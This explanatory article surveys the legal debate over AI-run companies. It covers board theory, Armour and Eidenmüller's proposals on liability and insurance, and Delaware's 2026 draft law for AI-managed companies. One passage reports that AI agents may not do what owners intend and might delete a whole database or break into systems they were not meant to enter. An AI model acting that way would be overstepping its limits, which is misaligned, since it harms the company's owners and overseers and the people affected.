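# Self-driving corporations and the role left to human directors: the legal debate

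## What do directors do, and what would a self-driving corporation be?

A self-driving corporation is a company in which AI systems, rather than people, make the highest decisions. Two law professors at Oxford, Armour and Eidenmüller, named the idea in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020). Since the late 2010s, scholars of company law have debated what the board of directors, the body with ultimate legal responsibility for managing a company or supervising its managers, would do in such a company. Some expect the board to disappear or to keep only a few tasks, chiefly setting the software's objectives and auditing what it does. Others answer that the conflicts of interest that boards exist to police would persist inside the technology. In large companies today, boards do less managing than the word "director" suggests.

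### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Shareholders supply its capital in return for votes, usually in proportion to their shares, and a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else. Officers, led by the chief executive, are hired to manage the company. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which sits between them and the officers.

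In a partnership, the owners generally run the business themselves. A majority of the partners decides ordinary business, and fundamental changes need everyone's consent. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) points out that neither rule would work for a company with a great many shareholders who come and go, because informing them all and getting them to agree would cost too much. Company law therefore gives all but the most fundamental decisions to the board, which delegates most of them to the officers. The officers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves them, monitors the results and chooses the officers. This division is a check on the quality of the officers' decisions. Having several directors instead of one lets them monitor each other and keeps one person's odd judgment from determining what the whole company does.

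Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* that company directors would never watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they give their own. Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, takes this passage as the classic statement of the problem with delegation. The losses that arise when managers who act for shareholders pursue their own interests, together with the cost of preventing this, are now called agency costs. Suppose a chief executive wants to run a bigger company for the pay and prestige, and so buys an unrelated manufacturer for more than it is worth. The shareholders bear both the overpayment and the fees of the auditors and directors who were supposed to stop it. Something like this happened on a large scale in the United States before the 1970s. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe conglomerate mergers that produced businesses too unwieldy to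 manage, while directors seemed unaware that the gains often came mainly from accounting conventions. A shareholder with a tiny stake had little reason to investigate and no easy way to act with the others.

Shareholders, like managers, can abuse a company. Armour and colleagues identify two further conflicts of the same kind, one between controlling and minority shareholders, and one between shareholders as a group and outsiders such as creditors and employees.

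### What the board is for

According to *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs* (2015), most legal scholars in recent decades have held that the board's job is to monitor management for the shareholders. A board whose main task is to supervise executives is called a monitoring board. In Gilson and Gordon's account, the typical American board of the 1950s and 1960s instead advised the chief executive, and its members were other officers, personal confidants, or the company's own lawyer or banker. Then Penn Central, a blue-chip railway company, went bankrupt, and it emerged that its board had not known how badly the business was doing. A scandal over foreign bribes and illegal campaign contributions followed. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg set out the monitoring model in a 1976 book, and boards filled up with independent directors, people with no other economic tie to the company.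 Gordon's *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* puts their share of seats on large public company boards at about 20% in 1950 and 75% in 2005. Committees of these directors took over the audit, executive pay, and the choice of new directors, the subjects on which managers and shareholders are most likely to disagree. Other countries, including Germany, separate supervision from management entirely, with a supervisory board of outsiders above a management board of executives.

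A monitoring board does not and could not run the business. The company statute of Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, requires management "by or under the direction of" a board, and large companies are managed almost entirely under the board's direction rather than by the board itself. Directors of the largest multinationals spend about seventeen hours a month on the job and learn almost everything second-hand, according to Alces (2011), in *Beyond the Board of Directors*. Meanwhile the companies have grown. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, Gilson and Gordon's example, the workforce grew from 9,662 to 252,539 between 1976 and 2017 and net revenue from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion, partly through mergers. Its board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002, because received wisdom held that small boards monitor best. Management largely sets the agenda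 of such a board and assembles its papers, and the share price is the main information directors get from anyone else.

Part-time boards have a mixed record as supervisors. Enron, the energy company at the centre of the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, had an audit committee made up solely of independent directors, as Gordon notes. JPMorgan Chase's monitoring board did not prevent the "London Whale" loss of 2012, $6.2 billion on trades that were supposed to reduce risk. But when an investigation of the insurer AIG began to show in 2005 that senior managers had taken part in questionable accounting, the lead independent director steered the board towards removing the chief executive. So a part-time board can use real power, though AIG's had an investigation to supply the facts. Open Casebook's *The Basics*, a set of law-school teaching materials, points out a further problem, which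 is that once directors monitor managers, somebody has to monitor the directors.

A rival theory holds that boards exist to mediate among everyone who contributes to a company, rather than to protect shareholders in particular. Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, start from the fact that executives, ordinary employees and sometimes creditors or a local community also contribute to what a company produces, and that nobody can say which part of the profit is whose. Many of them have made investments they cannot take elsewhere, such as the ten years an engineer has spent learning one firm's machines. Fixing shares of the profit in advance tempts each member of the team to slack, while dividing it afterwards leads to fights that waste part of it, and a contract that covered every contingency would be impossible to write. On this theory, the members solve the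 problem by giving up control to a "mediating board" that none of them commands, which coordinates the work, divides the proceeds and settles disputes. The board's distance from the shareholders, which looks like a defect if directors are the shareholders' agents, is what allows it to mediate.

*Team Production Revisited* (2021) finds that the theory still describes companies well, even though shareholders have gained a good deal of power since 1999. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) accepts the theory's description of who decides but finds it weaker on what criterion the board should use. Human mediators can get by without a stated criterion, but if software replaced them, someone would have to write its goal function, the stated objective that an AI system pursues.

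On either theory, directors owe fiduciary duties: a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. The business judgment rule softens the duty of care by keeping courts from second-guessing informed, good-faith and unconflicted board decisions, because judges often lack the information to tell a careful decision that went wrong from a careless one. The oversight duty, known in Delaware as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, requires directors to keep a reporting system in place and act on its warnings. They are liable only for failures serious enough to call their good faith into question. These rules were designed for human directors, and Armour and Eidenmüller note that an algorithm acts in neither good faith nor bad faith.

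### The ladder of AI autonomy

Armour and Eidenmüller distinguish three kinds of AI, which differ in how far they might displace these people. Assisted AI supports and improves decisions that humans make, augmented AI enables humans to do new things, and autonomous AI makes the decisions itself. In pricing, for example, a manager with assisted AI looks at a demand forecast and sets the price. With augmented AI, the manager can compare thousands of price combinations across a whole product range, which no human team could work through. An autonomous system sets the prices itself.

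Möslein had used this ladder before their article, citing a 2016 blog post from the consulting firm PwC. He defines each level by who holds the right to decide. Humans keep all decision rights when AI assists and share them with the machine when AI augments. Autonomous AI takes over all of them, either because people have come to trust it or because the decisions come too fast, or need too much data, for a person to make. His version is more useful for company law, which is largely a body of rules about who may decide what. He adds that the levels are points on a continuum, and that the important distinction for directors is between AI that supports them and AI that replaces them.

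The self-driving corporation, in which autonomous AI heads a whole company, is the highest level of autonomy. In 2020 Armour and Eidenmüller placed the great majority of business applications at the lower levels. They expected full autonomy to arrive first in self-driving subsidiaries, which are group companies that have one narrow function and are run wholly by AI. They also caution that "self-driving" is a metaphor with some heuristic value, not a direct analogy with cars. The caution is sensible because shareholders, employees and creditors disagree about what a company should aim for, whereas a passenger chooses a car's destination and there is seldom any dispute about whether it has arrived.

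### Three outcomes

People who discuss AI in the boardroom tend to conflate three situations that leave humans with very different roles.

In the mildest version, AI advises a human board. Directors receive forecasts, summaries and recommendations, and then they vote. The legal structure stays as it is. The directors might even do their job better, at least if the board rather than management controls the system, because they would have a source of information besides the executives they are supposed to monitor.

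The most extreme form of self-driving corporation has no human directors. Some jurisdictions prevent this through a natural-person requirement, which says that directors must be human beings. According to Armour and Eidenmüller, Delaware has this requirement for board members, but the Cayman Islands does not. *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021) reported that several US states were considering changes to their business-formation laws to accommodate completely automated businesses. When a company has no human directors, the debate shifts from what they contribute to who pays when the software causes harm.

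AI-run management under a human board falls between these. AI systems make the top-level company decisions, while human directors set the objectives and audit the results. The ladder does not cleanly separate this case from the fully self-driving corporation, since autonomous AI manages both, but here people still have the legal right to overrule it.

On an organisation chart, this looks much like what large companies already have. The board approves, monitors, and can replace whoever manages. Directors have not run the business for decades, so replacing executives with software might not change anything essential about the directors' own position. But directors today depend on managers for most of what they know, and boards of talented people have repeatedly failed to monitor. When they succeed, it is partly because managers are people, whose motives directors understand and whom they can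 question in person. It is not obvious that directors could do either with a system that may take more decisions in an afternoon than a part-time board could read about in a month.

Directors will probably remain legally in charge of the company. Möslein notes that they may delegate a great deal but must keep the core management decisions. The harder question, and the central one in the debate about AI-run management, is whether directors who set objectives and audit results would really govern the company or would have only nominal control, meaning legal authority over decisions without the information, ability or power to change them.

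## What did Armour and Eidenmüller predict for the board?

Armour and Eidenmüller predict that boards will first have more to do and that some companies will later have no human directors at all. As long as AI helps people make decisions, directors have to supervise the executives and also the choice of data and software. In a fully self-driving corporation, nobody remains to do this, so the law has to protect outsiders by other means.

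Armour and Eidenmüller start with what AI can do, then ask how businesses would use it, and then turn to the law. They chose this order because, in their view, much legal writing of the time assumed capabilities that no system had. Because they start with AI's capabilities, their conclusions depend on a description of AI from 2019 and 2020.

### AI as it stood in 2020

Most business AI at that time used supervised learning, which accounted for about 95% of machine-learning applications, according to a figure that Armour and Eidenmüller cite. In supervised learning, people label a large set of examples, such as old sales leads marked as won or lost. A program finds which features predict the label, and people check its predictions on examples it has not seen. The method fails when the training examples differ too much from the cases the program later handles. For instance, many developers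 trained email software on Enron's published emails, which were almost twenty years old and written in the American business idiom of their day.

When a company faces a question only once, such as whether to buy a particular rival, AI has no past examples to learn from. Most questions that reach top executives are of this kind, so Armour and Eidenmüller concluded that the AI of the day was "not going to replace humans in the C-suite". Systems that learn by trial and error had mastered the board game Go, but they needed a complete definition of success, which is rarely available in business. Estimates of how long AI would take to match general human intelligence ranged from a decade to two centuries.

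Much of this is out of date. A general-purpose language model can analyse a merger without a labelled collection of past ones. In 2020 there was no integrated software for managing a whole company. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the employees. (An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The experiment shows that people can now attempt AI-run management, but one small shop is little evidence of whether it is profitable.

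The 2020 article begins with Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong venture capital firm said it had appointed to its board in 2014. Legally, Vital was only an observer. In 2025, however, Kazakhstan gave an AI system a voting seat on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*.

Armour and Eidenmüller allowed for surprises like these. They thought AI's progress was too irregular to forecast, so they wanted lawmakers to prepare early. Most of their legal argument still holds after the change in technology, but their case for independent directors holds up less well.

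### Why oversight grows first

Armour and Eidenmüller expect automation to reduce what companies spend on guarding against self-interested staff, because automated processes carry out their instructions faithfully and fewer people remain who might put their own interests first. For example, if a company replaces its purchasing managers with software that ranks suppliers' bids, no manager can steer contracts to a friend's firm, and the company can stop paying auditors to look for such favours. They expect similar savings throughout the company. But someone still has to choose the software, pick its data, test it and decide what makes a good bid. If that person makes a mistake, or sets the software to favour one supplier, it affects every purchase the company makes.

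The remaining agency costs therefore come from a few strategic decisions near the top, each of which matters more than before. Total agency costs will not necessarily fall. Executives might, for example, use AI to make themselves harder to remove, or run surveillance software in breach of privacy law. The article cites Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche on the importance of these new decisions, though these two company law scholars are far more sceptical than Armour and Eidenmüller that technology can resolve the conflicts inside companies.

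Armour and Eidenmüller call the management of such decisions "data governance". It includes deciding which data the company may collect under privacy and copyright law, and which it can collect without upsetting its staff and customers. It also includes choosing a model and deciding how to judge it. A bank that screens payments for fraud can tune its system for precision, the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent, or for recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags. High precision saves investigators' time but may let more fraud through. Executives also have to ask whether the predictions serve the company's wider goals, since a model works with what people can measure, and share prices and turnover are easier to measure than ethical problems or long-term risks. Armour and Eidenmüller call the tendency to focus on what is easy to measure "dashboard myopia".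 Finally, the company has to reorganise work around the system, which may mean changing how it pays and promotes the people who use it.

Top executives make these decisions, so the board has to supervise them. Armour and Eidenmüller want more technical expertise on boards and see a case for a separate data governance committee. They are also fairly hopeful about independent directors, who normally find it hard to be both detached enough to count as independent and involved enough to be useful. Because supervised learning needs many similar examples, they expect companies to use it mainly for generic questions, and they think an outsider with general technical skills can judge how a company handles those. This was a reasonable inference in 2020. But once AI systems also advise on one-off strategic decisions, a director needs to know the particular company to tell good advice from bad, and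 part-time outsiders lack that knowledge.

Boards face legal pressure from their duty of oversight. Delaware's Supreme Court emphasised in 2019 that directors cannot delegate this duty and must have some board-level mechanism for supervising compliance. Armour and Eidenmüller conclude that directors will increasingly have to understand data governance to meet it. They also find the duty's good-faith standard too lenient. Deferring to a board's knowledge of its own business makes much less sense when poor data governance harms outsiders, as when a company saves money by neglecting the security of its customers' records. In those cases, they would remove the protection of the business judgment rule.

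### How directors disappear

Armour and Eidenmüller argue that if software comes to run companies better than people do, competition will eventually force companies to give up their human decision-makers, because those that keep them will be less efficient than their rivals. Some people foresee a legal ban on human driving, but Armour and Eidenmüller think a similar ban matters much less for companies, since market pressure will mostly bring about the change without one. Two other scholars, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, had proposed that companies hire professional firms to serve as their boards. Armour and Eidenmüller expect machines to take that role instead.

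The argument works better for executives than for directors. A dozen part-time directors cost a large company very little, so competition over costs gives it hardly any reason to abolish its board. The pressure to do so would have to come from the quality or speed of decisions. But a company could keep its directors and still gain most of the speed if they approved whatever the system proposed. Competition may therefore leave directors nominally in control more often than it removes them.

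The pressure is easier to see in a self-driving subsidiary. An AI system that is worse than a person at most things can still run a company that has few decisions to make, if the system is good at those decisions. One of the article's examples is the securitisation vehicle, a company that exists to hold a pool of loans or similar assets and pass the income to investors. Much of what it must do follows from rules its founders wrote at the start. The other example is a company that owns a single self-driving taxi. The company's software decides where to send the car, takes the orders and bills the passengers.

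A parent company has several reasons to set up such subsidiaries. Automation raises productivity, separate companies make each activity more transparent, and limited liability protects the rest of the group from one subsidiary's losses. The parent still has human directors, and its investors can hold them to account for the decision to automate. But a pedestrian injured by the taxi has no human director to pursue at the subsidiary. The oversight duty, which had just become more important, has no effect in a company without directors.

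Agency problems also stop being central. Software has no personal interest in salary or prestige, and in Armour and Eidenmüller's account it just optimises its goal function. The main questions become who sets the goal and what it is. German law requires the managers of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests, a phrase vague enough to leave them a good deal of discretion. A goal function would have to specify what that phrase leaves open, such as the time horizon and what to do when goals conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller expect a fierce public argument over these choices, because a machine would pursue a one-sided goal relentlessly. They ask whether anyone would want a nuclear power plant to be operated by a self-driving corporation whose main goal was to raise its share price in the short term.

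This part of the account is also dated. People instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language, and much of the agents' behaviour comes from training, so an agent may have no explicit goal function that anyone could read. Agents also do not reliably do what their owners intend. A software engineer who works on them at the University of Delaware told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an agent might delete a whole database or break into systems it was not meant to enter.

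If software could run a company better than people, requiring directors to be natural persons would serve a new purpose. Company law mostly helps investors and managers organise a business cheaply, and human directors would then be an extra cost. Armour and Eidenmüller say the main reason to insist on them would be to put people in charge of oversight, which would make the requirement a form of regulation, like a safety rule. They consider the traditional arguments for it weak, partly because most legal systems already allow a company to act as the managing partner of a partnership. So they ask what could protect outsiders if the law dropped the requirement.

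### The taxi company that cannot pay

An example with invented figures shows what a replacement for human directors would have to achieve. A taxi company holds $40,000. Its taxi has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the victims $1 million. The company could halve that risk by spending $300 a year on more frequent checks of the car's sensors.

The checks cost $300 and cut the expected harm from $1,000 a year to $500, so they are worth buying. But the company can never lose more than the $40,000 it holds. The checks reduce its own expected loss only from $40 to $20, and it will not spend $300 to save $20.

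| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly cost without checks | Expected yearly cost with checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| The company, uninsured | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| The company, with full insurance priced by risk | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, because a court judgment against it is worth little to the victim. A single company with 1,000 such taxis and $40 million could pay for the accident, so it would buy the checks for every car. If its owners split it into 1,000 companies with $40,000 each, none of those companies has a reason to buy the checks. The driving software is the same in both cases, so the problem comes from limited liability and is much older than AI.

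Armour and Eidenmüller make this point themselves, but they think autonomous AI could make the problem far worse. The law can hold human managers personally liable for certain harms, which discourages them from taking risks with other people's safety, and a company without managers lacks this check. AI may also make the splitting cheaper, since even 1,000 companies would need no human directors. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making shareholders pay a company's debts, but generally only when someone has abused the corporate form, and an ordinary accident involves no such abuse.

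### What would take the directors' place

The first replacement applies when the company registers. The law would define a corridor of permitted corporate objectives and goal functions, and the founders would declare that their company falls within it. If the company left the corridor at any later point, the state would wind it up and strike it off the register. Armour and Eidenmüller do not want registrars to choose among applicants according to what seems socially acceptable, because the uncertainty would deter risky but profitable investment and officials might restrict business arbitrarily. They leave open what the corridor would contain and how anyone would verify that the software pursued the declared goal. The declaration would be hard to check for an agent without an explicit goal function.

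Software with a permitted goal can still break the law while pursuing it. Armour and Eidenmüller use the term "algorithmic failure" for an unlawful act by an algorithm that causes physical or financial harm. They would hold the company liable because it is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The company decides which algorithms to use, how to configure them, where to deploy them and how they interact, and it takes the profits. Liability would give it a reason to take precautions. For the same reason, they reject proposals to concentrate liability on the software's vendor.

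Their own taxi example complicates this. In a footnote, they identify the manufacturer as the least-cost avoider for self-driving cars. Eidenmüller and Wagner reprinted the article in *Law by Algorithm* (2021), whose chapter on robot liability also treats the manufacturer as the best cost avoider. On that logic, the manufacturer should pay when faulty driving software causes a collision, and the taxi company should pay when it skips sensor checks or sends the car out on an icy night. A victim may find it hard to show which happened.

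Armour and Eidenmüller favour strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, many victims would get nothing, and courts would struggle to decide how much care a company should take with an algorithm. A negligence rule also fails to control how much of a risky activity companies carry out. Suppose the taxi earns $700 a year before the cost of safety checks and accidents. The checks cost $300, and even with them the expected harm is $500, so running the taxi costs society $800 and it should stay off the road. If the law requires only reasonable care, the company buys the checks, owes the victims nothing and keeps $400. Under strict liability, a company with enough money to pay the victims would lose $100 a year and stop running the taxi.

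European product liability law excused producers if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. Armour and Eidenmüller would not allow self-driving corporations this defence, because it would turn strict liability back into negligence. They accept that strict liability discourages innovation and think each country will have to weigh that for itself.

Strict liability does little when the company cannot pay. The taxi company still saves only $20 by buying the checks, however much it legally owes. One remedy would be to require more capital, but capital rules do not protect creditors well because losses may have used up the money by the time of a crisis. A very high minimum would also keep new firms out of the market.

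Armour and Eidenmüller therefore propose compulsory liability insurance. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, perhaps different for each line of business, and a self-driving corporation without human directors could register only with proof of cover. Insurers would charge riskier companies more. In the taxi example, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fully covered company would pay a premium of about $1,000 without the checks and $500 with them, so the saving would be enough to pay for the checks.

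The result depends on how much cover the law requires and whether the premium falls when the company buys the checks. If the law required only $200,000 of cover, the checks would save the company about $120 a year, and it still wouldn't buy them. It would need more than $560,000 of cover, on top of its own $40,000, before the checks were worth their $300 cost. If the insurer charged every taxi the same premium, a fully covered company would gain nothing from safety, which is even less than the original $20.

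Armour and Eidenmüller trust private insurers to price these risks better than public agencies could. That may be right for taxis, which have accidents often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but it is less clear for AI systems with no record of past claims, or for failures that affect many systems at once. If one faulty update caused a million-dollar accident in each of 1,000 taxis, the insurers would owe $1 billion in a year when they had expected to pay about $1 million.

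The main alternative is pro rata liability, which would make each shareholder owe the victims a share of the unpaid damages equal to their share of the company. After the $1 million accident, the taxi company could pay only $40,000, so each of ten equal shareholders would owe $96,000 of the remaining $960,000. The idea goes back to a 1991 article by Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman. Armour and Eidenmüller find it convincing for victims of accidents and similar wrongs, but they are cautious because limited liability helps risky businesses raise money. Shareholders can also hide behind chains of foreign companies, whereas a registrar can easily check for an insurance certificate. Armour and Eidenmüller expect self-driving subsidiaries to come first, and a subsidiary's only shareholder may be its parent company, which victims can find fairly easily but which may not have the money to pay.

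### Why they expect a race to the bottom

A country that adopted all this would put itself at a disadvantage, because governments compete for AI investment and investors prefer light regulation. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect states to offer ever laxer rules, at least in the short run. They note that Switzerland already worried that even laxer laws abroad would draw business away from Zug, its centre for cryptocurrency firms.

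Some countries try to stop companies from choosing a lenient legal system by applying the law of a company's "real seat", the place where its day-to-day management happens. For a human management team, that place is usually easy to identify. The founders of a self-driving corporation can register it in a place with lax rules and arrange for its real seat to be there too, so that those rules apply wherever it does business. Armour and Eidenmüller consider it naive to expect states to cooperate voluntarily. They have more hope for the European Union, which can bind its members, and they recommend that international bodies draft model laws.

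Delaware has the most to gain or lose of any US state, but Armour and Eidenmüller thought it would be unwise for Delaware to join the competition. They suggested that it might instead work with AI developers on a "legal operating system" for companies that use AI, and so persuade federal or international regulators that they don't need to intervene.

### Delaware's draft law

Six years later, Delaware is trying something close to this. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that one of its subcommittees was drafting rules for a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules, to test AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would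 have a single owner, called its member. During the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware business entity and could not be another AIC.

The AIC is very nearly a self-driving subsidiary. It has no board, but if its member is an ordinary corporation, human directors sit on the member's board. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and may read all of its records, change how the agent works, or dissolve the company. Because an algorithm acts in neither good nor bad faith, under the draft the agent is presumed to know whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and to intend whatever consequences a prudent person would foresee.

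Each AIC must file a statement of its purpose, and a court may dissolve it for acting outside that purpose. Armour and Eidenmüller attach a similar sanction to their corridor, but the AIC's statement describes its business, such as running a taxi, and need not specify what the agent should maximise. The member can amend the statement at any time. The draft also gives officials the discretion that Armour and Eidenmüller opposed, since a committee chaired by the Secretary of State decides which applicants may take part and nobody can appeal against its decision. Banking is the only lawful business that the bill itself rules out. When Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think a company would do it.

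On liability, the Delaware General Assembly draft relies on capital, the remedy that Armour and Eidenmüller had thought inadequate. It does not make an AIC strictly liable or require insurance. The member is not liable if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred, unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must, among other things, have enough capital for its business and hold at least the minimum cash that the Secretary of State sets. If officials and courts accepted $40,000 as enough for a taxi, the company in the example would qualify and would still have no reason to buy the checks.

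But another clause requires the member to add capital whenever necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. After the accident, the taxi company would owe $1 million and hold $40,000. Read literally, the clause would oblige the member to make up the difference, so the liability shield would protect the member from very little. The plan's supporters clearly intend a real shield. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the member is shielded from the AIC's debts unless the member fails to capitalise the company or misuses it. Unless the drafters clarify whether the member must cover such a shortfall, a court will have to decide, and the taxi company's reason to buy the checks depends on the answer.

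The politics look much as Armour and Eidenmüller expected. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, founder of Norm Ai, the company that leads the partnership developing the AIC, warn that without a lawful home in the United States the activity "will migrate offshore". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm that is building it. A state senator, quoted in Delaware News, welcomed the sandbox for putting Delaware "ahead of other states". The state also has money at stake, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues.

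This shows that states compete, but the draft includes safeguards and is not simply a race to the bottom. AICs would remain subject to Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws. They would have to tell everyone they deal with that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it, and officials could suspend them. The bill's definitions also seem to limit AICs in the trial to dealing with other organisations, so a taxi AIC would need business customers. But participants could ask for exemptions from state rules, and, as Quinn notes, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records they give regulators. The safeguards also give most protection to people who choose to deal with an AIC. A pedestrian hit by its taxi would have made no such choice, and any compensation would depend on how much money the company has.

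Armour and Eidenmüller thought Delaware's success would depend largely on how easily federal or international regulators could intervene. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the plan. By mid-November nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, which will probably take it up in 2027.

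## What do other scholars leave for human directors to do?

Armour and Eidenmüller expect directors to have more to supervise at first, but no role in a fully self-driving corporation. Other scholars divide the work between people and technology differently. A board today monitors the managers and sets the company's strategy. Some proposals would hand only the monitoring to technology, one would eventually hand over everything, and several would keep the human board but give an AI system a seat on it.

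### Boards that choose the algorithms

Hamdani, Hashai and colleagues (2018), in *Technological progress and the future of the corporation*, ask what would happen if a board used algorithms for all its main monitoring tasks. Software would nominate new directors, choose and remove the chief executive, set executives' pay, and approve major decisions. The directors' only monitoring task would be to choose the software. They would have more time for strategy, so boards would need fewer accounting experts and more people with business experience.

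The case for this is that human monitoring works badly. Directors often get their seats through personal connections, and many scholars think managers capture their boards, which then pay them generously. An algorithm has no personal ties to managers. Hamdani and colleagues cite a 2018 working paper in which Erel and others used machine learning to propose directors, and the people it proposed went on to outperform a sample of serving directors. This is encouraging, but appointing directors is an unusually easy case because companies appoint thousands every year, which gives a program many past appointments to learn from. It has far fewer comparable cases for deciding whether to dismiss a particular chief executive or approve a particular merger.

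Hamdani and colleagues expect that if all companies worked this way, company law would focus on the quality of the algorithms. Shareholders would sue less often over board decisions, because an approved algorithm has no discretion to abuse. Approval would resemble that of new drugs, with tests for good average performance and for rare but serious failures. As a first step, regulators could require a board to tell shareholders whenever it rejects the candidate its own algorithm proposed.

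That rule would be easy to evade. Suppose the chief executive's staff shortlist three programs, and one of them favours candidates with long careers in the industry, many of whom the chief executive knows. If the board picks that program and always follows it, the board never has anything to report. Drug-style testing would catch a program that chooses bad directors, but probably not one that chooses competent directors who are friendly to the chief executive.

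The claim that algorithms have no discretion is also less convincing now. A language model that assesses a merger weighs open-ended considerations and may answer differently when someone rewords the question. Strategy looks less secure as a human task than it did in 2018, since directors can now ask the same models for strategic advice.

### Shareholders who watch for themselves

Yermack (2015), in *Corporate Governance and Blockchains*, considers a different technology, the blockchain, which would let shareholders do much of the monitoring directly. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers, with time-stamped entries that are prohibitively hard to rewrite later. If a company's shares traded on an open blockchain, and investors could tell who owned which account, they would see at once when an executive bought or sold shares. Executives could also no longer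 backdate their share options to a day when the price was lower.

A company could go further and post all its ordinary business transactions. Anyone could then draw up its accounts for any period and spot a suspicious payment to an insider without waiting for managers to disclose it. Yermack puts the potential saving in the United States at the accounting industry's entire revenue, more than $50 billion a year, which he describes as the social cost of mistrusting managers. Shareholder votes would also become more reliable. He quotes a Delaware lawyer's estimate that when a vote is closer than 55 to 45 per cent, nobody can verify who won. Management wins a disproportionate number of close votes, so he expects dissident candidates to win more often if votes are counted accurately.

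Directors would keep all their legal powers under Yermack's proposal, but they would matter somewhat less in vouching for the company's figures, since shareholders could check those themselves. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) nevertheless count Yermack among the "tech proponents", whose view that technology may eradicate long-standing problems of corporate governance Enriques and Zetzsche reject.

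The main difficulty is that somebody has to look at all this information. According to figures Yermack cites, average turnout in shareholder votes in 2015 was 83% for institutions and only 28% for households. Shareholders who don't vote are unlikely to check a ledger. Activist funds, which buy stakes in badly run companies and press for changes, would look hardest, but an open ledger might drive them away by revealing their purchases. Suppose a fund spends $2 million investigating a company, then plans to buy 5 million shares at $10 and sell them at $11 once management has improved, for a gain of $5 million. If other investors see it buying and immediately bid the price up to $10.80, the gain falls to $1 million, which is less than the investigation cost.

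Yermack recognises this problem and suggests that some companies might adopt an open blockchain as a defence against activists and takeovers. He also cites economic models that predict the opposite, because openness could make shares easier to trade and therefore make a stake cheaper to build. An open blockchain could therefore either strengthen or weaken monitoring.

A ledger also records what a company paid but not whether the purchase was wise, so a chief executive who overpaid for an unrelated manufacturer would still leave an accurate entry. Competitors could read the ledger too. Under a possible solution from Hamdani and colleagues, a regulator would get confidential access to a company's information, analyze it with AI, and publish only a fixed set of measures. This would protect business secrets, but shareholders would have to trust the regulator's choice of measures, so they would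 no longer be monitoring the company directly.

### Boards that disappear

Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, leaves the least for people to do. He divides management into administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, and judgment work, which takes creative, strategic and interpersonal skill and is most of what boards do. "Skeptics" think judgment work will always need people, while "believers" expect machines to match or surpass them. Petrin sides with the believers because he finds it easier to imagine machines that beat us at everything than to imagine that humans will always be better at something. When he wrote, experts thought highly advanced machine intelligence could arrive in 20 to 30 years. The full article, *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2020), presents the consequences as a thought experiment.

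In Petrin's thought experiment, AI gradually replaces the human members of the board. Once software can reproduce the benefits of a group discussion and make better decisions faster, the company has a "fused board", a single program in place of several people. The board then merges with management, Petrin argues, because properly programmed software would greatly reduce agency costs, leaving a board little to monitor, and would have time to do both the board's work and the daily management. During the transition, people would still supervise the AI, and the law would have to settle how closely they must supervise it and how much they may delegate. By the end, people would have no role on the board or in management.

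Much depends on the software being programmed properly. Suppose a fault makes it overvalue takeover targets. In a fused system, the fault would affect both the proposal to buy a company and the decision to approve it, whereas a separate board might notice the error. Letting several copies of the program vote would not help much, because they would all share the fault. Using programs from different suppliers would work better, but then the company would have a multi-member board again.

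### Suing the software's maker

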